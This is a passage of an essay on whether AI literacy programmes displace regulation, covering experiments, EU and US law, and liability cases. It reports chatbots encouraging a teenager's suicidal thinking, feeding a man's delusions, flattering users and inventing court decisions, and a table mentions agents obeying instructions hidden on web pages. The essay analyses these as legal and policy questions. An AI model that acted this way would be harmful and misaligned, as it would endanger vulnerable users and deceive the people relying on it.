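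In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) also measured blame. In two experiments with a total of 1,800 people, some participants learned about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others learned about taxes and mandates. The first group was more likely to hold individuals responsible instead of organisations, and more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform. Awareness campaigns are the closest thing to AI literacy in any of these experiments. But learning about taxes and mandates may have led the second group to blame organisations more, which would account for some of the difference.

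Hagmann and Loewenstein worked on both sets of studies, so it matters whether other researchers get the same results. Yagnaraman (2024) replicated the effect of the energy nudge on support for a carbon tax, but found no such effect for geoengineering (large-scale technical intervention in the climate). This is some evidence against the theory of false hope, since geoengineering also offers a way to avoid changing how people live.

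Other results are evidence against crowding out. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, asked 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students to rate ten climate policies. Some saw mostly lifestyle changes, others mostly government measures, and the rest an even mix. In a second experiment, about 625 Australian adults each saw only individual solutions, only systemic ones, or a science quiz. What people saw did not affect how much they supported systemic policies or how much responsibility they gave to government in either experiment. The second experiment was probably large enough to detect an effect as big as the average Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found.

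Some correlations in the same research fit the critics' argument better. People who thought individual action was effective supported climate policy more, but they also put more of the responsibility on individuals relative to governments. This suggests that people who blame careless users may still want the government to regulate the product.

Longer-term evidence also shows little crowding out. Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) describes a study that followed nearly 2,800 people for four years. According to *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?*, people who did more for the climate in their own lives also supported climate policies more in the same year. But changes in a person's habits did not reliably predict later changes in their policy support.

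The choice people face may explain much of the disagreement. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein let participants introduce the easy remedy as a policy alongside the tax, while Ghasemi and colleagues showed people lifestyle changes and government measures and then asked for their views. A pupil in a lesson on chatbots is more like Ghasemi's participants, because nobody is asking her to choose between the lesson and a law. A minister deciding what to do about AI is more like Hagmann's participants, and may see a literacy campaign as a way to avoid a fight with companies. If AI literacy crowds out regulation, this is therefore more likely to happen in government than in the classroom.

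### Evidence on AI itself

None of these experiments involved AI, and the closest test was not about literacy. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 Americans short accounts of harms, such as a student copying a wrong answer from an AI system into his maths homework. Participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from 1 (most responsible) to 3 (least responsible). Before reading anything else, they ranked the user as most responsible, at about 1.8 on average, compared with 2.0 for the developer or deployer.

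People may therefore blame users even without literacy programmes. Chater and Loewenstein would expect this, since psychologists have long found that people overestimate the role of individuals and underestimate that of circumstances. But the accounts made that answer more likely, because most described someone who had failed to check an AI system's output or had used it to deceive. The categories also overlapped. For example, a restaurant whose chatbot gives a customer false information about allergies is both a user and a deployer.

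Hou and colleagues had 97 of the participants read articles about AI's dangers, including warnings of catastrophe. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society as more negative and had somewhat less confidence in safety testing, but the rankings for users and developers hardly changed. Making people more aware of AI's risks does not seem to shift blame towards companies, at least within one session and for everyday harms like these.

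A direct test would randomly assign adults to a lesson on checking chatbot answers, the same lesson plus a section on what developers control and who regulates them, or an unrelated lesson. Afterwards, participants would say who was responsible for a harm and whether developers should be liable for it, and they could sign a real petition. If learning to check answers leads people to hold developers less responsible, support for liability should be lowest after the lesson that covers only checking.

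Government behaviour is even harder to interpret. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a law to promote AI literacy in California's schools. The timing is consistent with literacy crowding out regulation, but in the same weeks he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, some of which put duties on companies, and a year later he signed SB 53. He could have vetoed SB 1047 for the reasons its opponents gave, whether or not schools taught AI literacy.

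No study measures whether literacy programmes lead developers to change their products less. X restricted Grok's image tools within weeks of blaming users, which is a small piece of evidence that blaming users does not protect a company for long.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of literacy programmes can point to Navigator's polling and *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which found that people who use AI often or know more about it still want it regulated. This counts against the idea that familiarity makes the public complacent, but it doesn't show how a literacy course affects the people who take it. A person may also want regulation in general and still blame the user when something goes wrong.

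Another reply is that literacy can include knowing whom to hold to account. Lund and Teel propose that literacy teaching cover using AI for one's own purposes, questioning how it produces answers, and taking part in its governance. The third part would include learning how governments regulate AI and how to respond to public consultations. They note that the consultation on the European Union's AI Act drew more than 400 responses. Parents and teachers in New York's schools had not been taught to take part in this way, but they sent thousands of comments on the city's draft AI policy before officials tightened it.

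Lund and Teel have not tested their proposal, and a course on governance could fail in the same way as other courses that only inform people. Raimi (2022) gives more practical advice on designing individual remedies for climate change so that they don't crowd out policy. Raimi advises organisers to promote specific actions that have a large effect, be accurate about how effective they are, choose actions related to the policies they want, and present each action as a step towards a larger goal. A bank could follow this advice by teaching customers to ring relatives back on a known number, telling them this will not stop every fraud, and explaining how to report a cloned voice to the authorities.

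Defenders also reply that users can prevent some harms with little effort, and that it would be wrong to leave people unprotected while legislators argue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested brief warnings in two experiments with 3,208 participants. The warnings reduced the effect of AI conversations on people's attitudes and beliefs by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warnings did not simply make them suspicious of it.

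This effect is much larger than that of most lessons on spotting wrong answers, perhaps because people can resist persuasion without knowing the facts. But some of the arguments that people rejected may have been sound. Developers can also reduce persuasion directly by training models not to push political views, which would protect even people who never see a warning.

Experts seem to regard government regulation and media literacy as compatible. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), specialists rated five remedies, including these two. Between 63% and 74% of them gave each remedy at least 5 out of 7 for effectiveness, and regulation had the highest share. They disagreed more when they had to rank the remedies. For media literacy, 26% ranked it most effective and 24% least effective, while 30% ranked regulation most effective and 15% least effective.

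### When each side is right

Which side is right depends partly on what users can do about a particular harm. The table gives four examples.

| Harm | What a user can do | What a company or regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice asks for money | Hang up and ring the usual number | Restrict cloning tools, delay unusual payments |
| A companion chatbot makes a lonely teenager dependent on it | Very little, since the person at risk may not see the problem | Change the product, set and enforce age limits |
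| An AI agent obeys instructions hidden on a web page | Limit its access and approve payments | Set safer defaults, build agents that resist such attacks |
| A diagnostic tool gives a doctor a wrong answer | Check it, if she has the time and expertise | Test the tool, display doubt, pay for a second opinion |

The defenders have the better case where users can follow a simple rule without expert knowledge, as with the cloned voice. Teaching the rule costs little and helps people immediately, even if a law follows later. The critics' case is stronger where users can't see the fault, had no choice about using the product, or are the people least able to protect themselves. People in those situations mostly can't do what a course teaches, so it is unfair to blame them for failing.

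Crowding out depends on the politics as well as the harm. It is most likely when a government or company offers literacy in place of a rule, exaggerates what literacy can achieve, and faces a rule that would be costly. It is less likely when a programme accompanies a rule, or when no rule is under discussion and the alternative is to do nothing. A literacy programme can therefore benefit the people who take it and still be a poor reason for a legislator to vote against a safety standard.

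## How laws and courts treat what users know

Critics of AI literacy programmes fear that users who learn to check an AI system's answers will be blamed for its mistakes. Laws and court rulings are evidence of whether that fear is justified, because they determine who must teach whom and who pays when somebody is hurt. The European Union places its AI literacy duty on companies, not the public. In the most prominent American case so far, a driver's carelessness reduced the damages the manufacturer owed but did not eliminate them. Courts have decided few cases about chatbots.

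### The European duty to train staff

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers deployers and "providers", the Act's term for developers and others who sell an AI system under their own name. As first written, it required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf. A hospital that uses AI diagnostic software therefore has to train its doctors, but neither the hospital nor the software company has to teach patients.

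The AI Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers "affected persons", such as job applicants whom a system ranks. But Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them. People who use AI for purely personal reasons have no duties as deployers under the Act, so a company cannot rely on Article 4 to claim that a private user was obliged to understand its chatbot.

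Penalties for breaching Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which covers AI literacy, are weak. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act sets no fine for a breach, which he found strange for a legal obligation. Penalties instead depend on each country's law. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, national authorities were due to start enforcing the duty on 3 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* notes that private parties could try to enforce it earlier.

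Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace the mandatory duty. Lawmakers kept the duty but weakened it in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The new version took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Enforcement was due to begin a week later, so national authorities never enforced the stricter version.

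| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers |
| Whom they must train | Staff and others who operate AI for them | The same people |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they can | Take measures to support the development of literacy, without guaranteeing any level |
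| What public bodies must do | Nothing under this article | Help companies comply, publish practical examples and adopt recommendations |

The amendment lowered the standard but did not move the duty to users. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed this as a pragmatic adjustment, and employers would find it hard to guarantee what each member of staff understands. But a company can now probably comply by offering a short course, even if the course doesn't change how anyone uses AI. Most short lessons that researchers have tested did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

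For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes training one of several safeguards. Under Article 9, providers must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Under Article 14, they must also build the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and can be fined if they don't. These duties would do more than Article 4 to protect a doctor from a misleading system, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

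The Omnibus's ban on "nudification" apps also covers systems sold for other purposes, if their design makes such images foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that people report. Under this rule, a company could not answer complaints just by blaming its users, as X did at first.

### An American framework that binds nobody

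The United States has encouraged AI literacy training without requiring it. On 13 February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) sent its AI Literacy Framework to state workforce agencies, community colleges, apprenticeship agencies and state education officials. In the accompanying notice, the department calls the framework "voluntary guidance" and encourages recipients to use it when they design courses. Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers* confirms that the framework creates no new legal requirements for employers.

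Girdley's *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy* lists the framework's five content areas: understanding AI principles, exploring uses, directing AI, evaluating its output and using it responsibly. The framework also recommends learning by doing and teaching AI in the context of a person's work.

The American framework is meant for more people than Article 4 is, including students and job seekers, but an employer that ignores it breaks no law. Injured customers might still cite it in a lawsuit as evidence of what a careful employer does, and the court could decide how much weight to give it.

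### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

Neither text sets out who pays when an AI system harms someone. In the United States, that is mostly a matter of state law on negligence and product liability, which makes companies liable for harm from defective products. Engineers and courts generally expect a manufacturer first to design a danger out if it reasonably can, then to guard against what it cannot remove, and finally to warn people about what is left. For example, a maker of electric saws might redesign the saw so that the blade stops when it touches skin, fit a cover over the blade, and print a warning about the remaining risk.

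Warnings come last because they work only if people read, remember and can follow them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law published by the American Law Institute in 1998, applies the same reasoning. If a manufacturer could reasonably have removed a danger through a safer design, a warning that leaves much of it in place is not an adequate substitute.

The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when the tyre exploded and injured him. An illustrated label on the tyre warned against this. The court still upheld the finding against Goodrich, because a safer design was available and a mechanic could overlook or forget the label.

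The rule has limits. In many states the injured person has to show that a reasonable safer design existed, and a kitchen knife has to be sharp to work. Developers can't yet remove every false answer from a chatbot, so a warning may be the best available remedy for some errors. By contrast, when users complained about flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update, OpenAI restored the previous version within days, which would help someone harmed by the update argue that a safer design was available.

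The EU will have a similar rule under its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to its preamble, warnings cannot make a defective product safe. Companies cannot use a contract to exclude their liability under the directive, but a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

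### Tesla's driver and Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury can divide the blame when a user relies too much on an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

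McGee told the court that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator and the company tells drivers to stay attentive. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to expect too much of it.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla owed about $43 million of the roughly $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. McGee's carelessness therefore cut the compensation Tesla owed by two thirds, but Tesla was still liable for its own part in the crash.

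Neither victim was using the car. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of compensation, so the more blame a jury assigns to the user, the less the victims can recover from the manufacturer. They have to get the rest from the user, who may not have the money. Literacy programmes that led juries to expect more of users could therefore leave bystanders with less compensation.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that the punitive award had no legal basis, partly because the jury had held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, not on how much it contributed to the crash, so a company that caused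 a third of the harm can still have been reckless.

Another brief from the same month could matter more for AI developers. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), a business coalition has asked the court to reject any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, the developer of a new kind of product could more easily defend a risky design by showing that its rivals do the same. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending.

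### Breaking the terms of use

OpenAI made a more direct argument about user responsibility in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and given him harmful information. In its answer of 25 November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

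OpenAI also attributed the harm to what it called Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit* reports that the company cited terms that restricted use by under-18s, prohibited content about suicide and self-harm, and stated that people used ChatGPT at their "sole risk". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

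OpenAI's claim that the misuse was "unforeseeable" is probably the weakest part of its argument. California's standard jury instructions make misuse a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had a rule against discussing self-harm and had trained ChatGPT to recommend help, so it evidently expected that some people in distress would talk to it. It is also unsurprising that teenagers would ignore an age limit. OpenAI's separate claim that ChatGPT did not cause the death may be stronger, since proving what caused a suicide is difficult.

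No jury has decided any of this. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Lawyers behind four more lawsuits, filed on 14 October, expect those cases to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

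Terms of use protect a company even less against people who never accepted them. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Adams was not a party to any terms he accepted when he signed up. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge allowed his estate's case to continue alongside her estate's state case. Both cases include claims over ChatGPT's design and warnings.

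OpenAI and other developers could still win by persuading courts that product liability does not apply to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit that preceded Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers, the company argued that its chatbot was a service that conveyed ideas and that the constitutional right to free speech protected its output. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that the court, at an early stage, treated the app as a product and let the claims continue. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) finds that courts increasingly ask whether a particular software feature works like part of an ordinary product. This lets them consider safeguards, default settings and foreseeable misuse without deciding whether software in general is a product.

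The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely mainly on what the company told people. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety and promoted ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, while knowing of dangers it had failed to fix. If they prove this, users' trust will count against OpenAI, because the deception would have caused it. OpenAI could point to its disclaimers, and a court would have to decide whether an ordinary parent would have believed those or the promotion.

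### Lawyers who trusted ChatGPT

Professionals have much less excuse for relying on false answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and got six court decisions that did not exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca did not check the decisions before signing the document that cited them.

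On 22 June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. Schwartz said he did not know ChatGPT could make things up, but that did not excuse him, because lawyers must check what they submit whatever tool they use. The judge saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI for help. He punished the lawyers largely because they stood by the decisions after the airline and the court questioned them. He also dismissed the lawsuit because their client had filed it too late.

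Courts have continued to fine lawyers as the danger has become better known. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing a brief full of quotations that ChatGPT had invented, and published its opinion as a warning to others. He too said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent quotations.

These rulings hold the user responsible, but they do not clear OpenAI, which was not a party to either case. A lawyer's duty to the court also predates AI and does not depend on any course the lawyer has taken. Extending the same duty to a teenager or a patient would be a large step, since neither has a lawyer's training or access to legal databases.

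### When a user's knowledge helps the developer

A developer benefited from what a user knew in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its answer included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge ruled for the company, partly on the ground that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the document, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl had seen it produce false information before. He checked the claim and did not publish it. Walters also showed no losses. The ruling does not bind other courts.

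The effect of knowledge depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What a user's knowledge can do | Main case | Latest stage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe design | Increase the user's share of the blame, but not excuse a danger the company could reasonably have removed | *Benavides v. Tesla* | Appeal pending |
| Inadequate warning | Defeat the claim if the danger was obvious or the user already knew about it | *Raine v. OpenAI* | Before trial |
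| False statement about someone | Defeat the claim if the reader had good reason not to believe it | *Walters v. OpenAI* | OpenAI won in the trial court |
| Professional negligence or misconduct | Little, since a professional must check anyway | *Mata v. Avianca* | Closed |

Wider AI literacy would help developers most against claims that they failed to warn users. American law generally does not require a company to warn people about dangers that everybody knows. Once nearly everyone knows that chatbots invent facts, a plaintiff who claims he should have been warned about this will probably lose. The same knowledge would not defeat a claim that the developer should have built a safer product, although the jury could blame the user for carelessness.

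Public knowledge could also change what counts as a defect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raine family argues that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. If people learn to expect chatbots to encourage harmful ideas, developers could argue that a chatbot that does so is no more dangerous than expected. California also lets plaintiffs argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, regardless of what the public expects. The new European directive refers to the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts have yet to decide how either standard applies to a chatbot that harms someone who knew it could be wrong.
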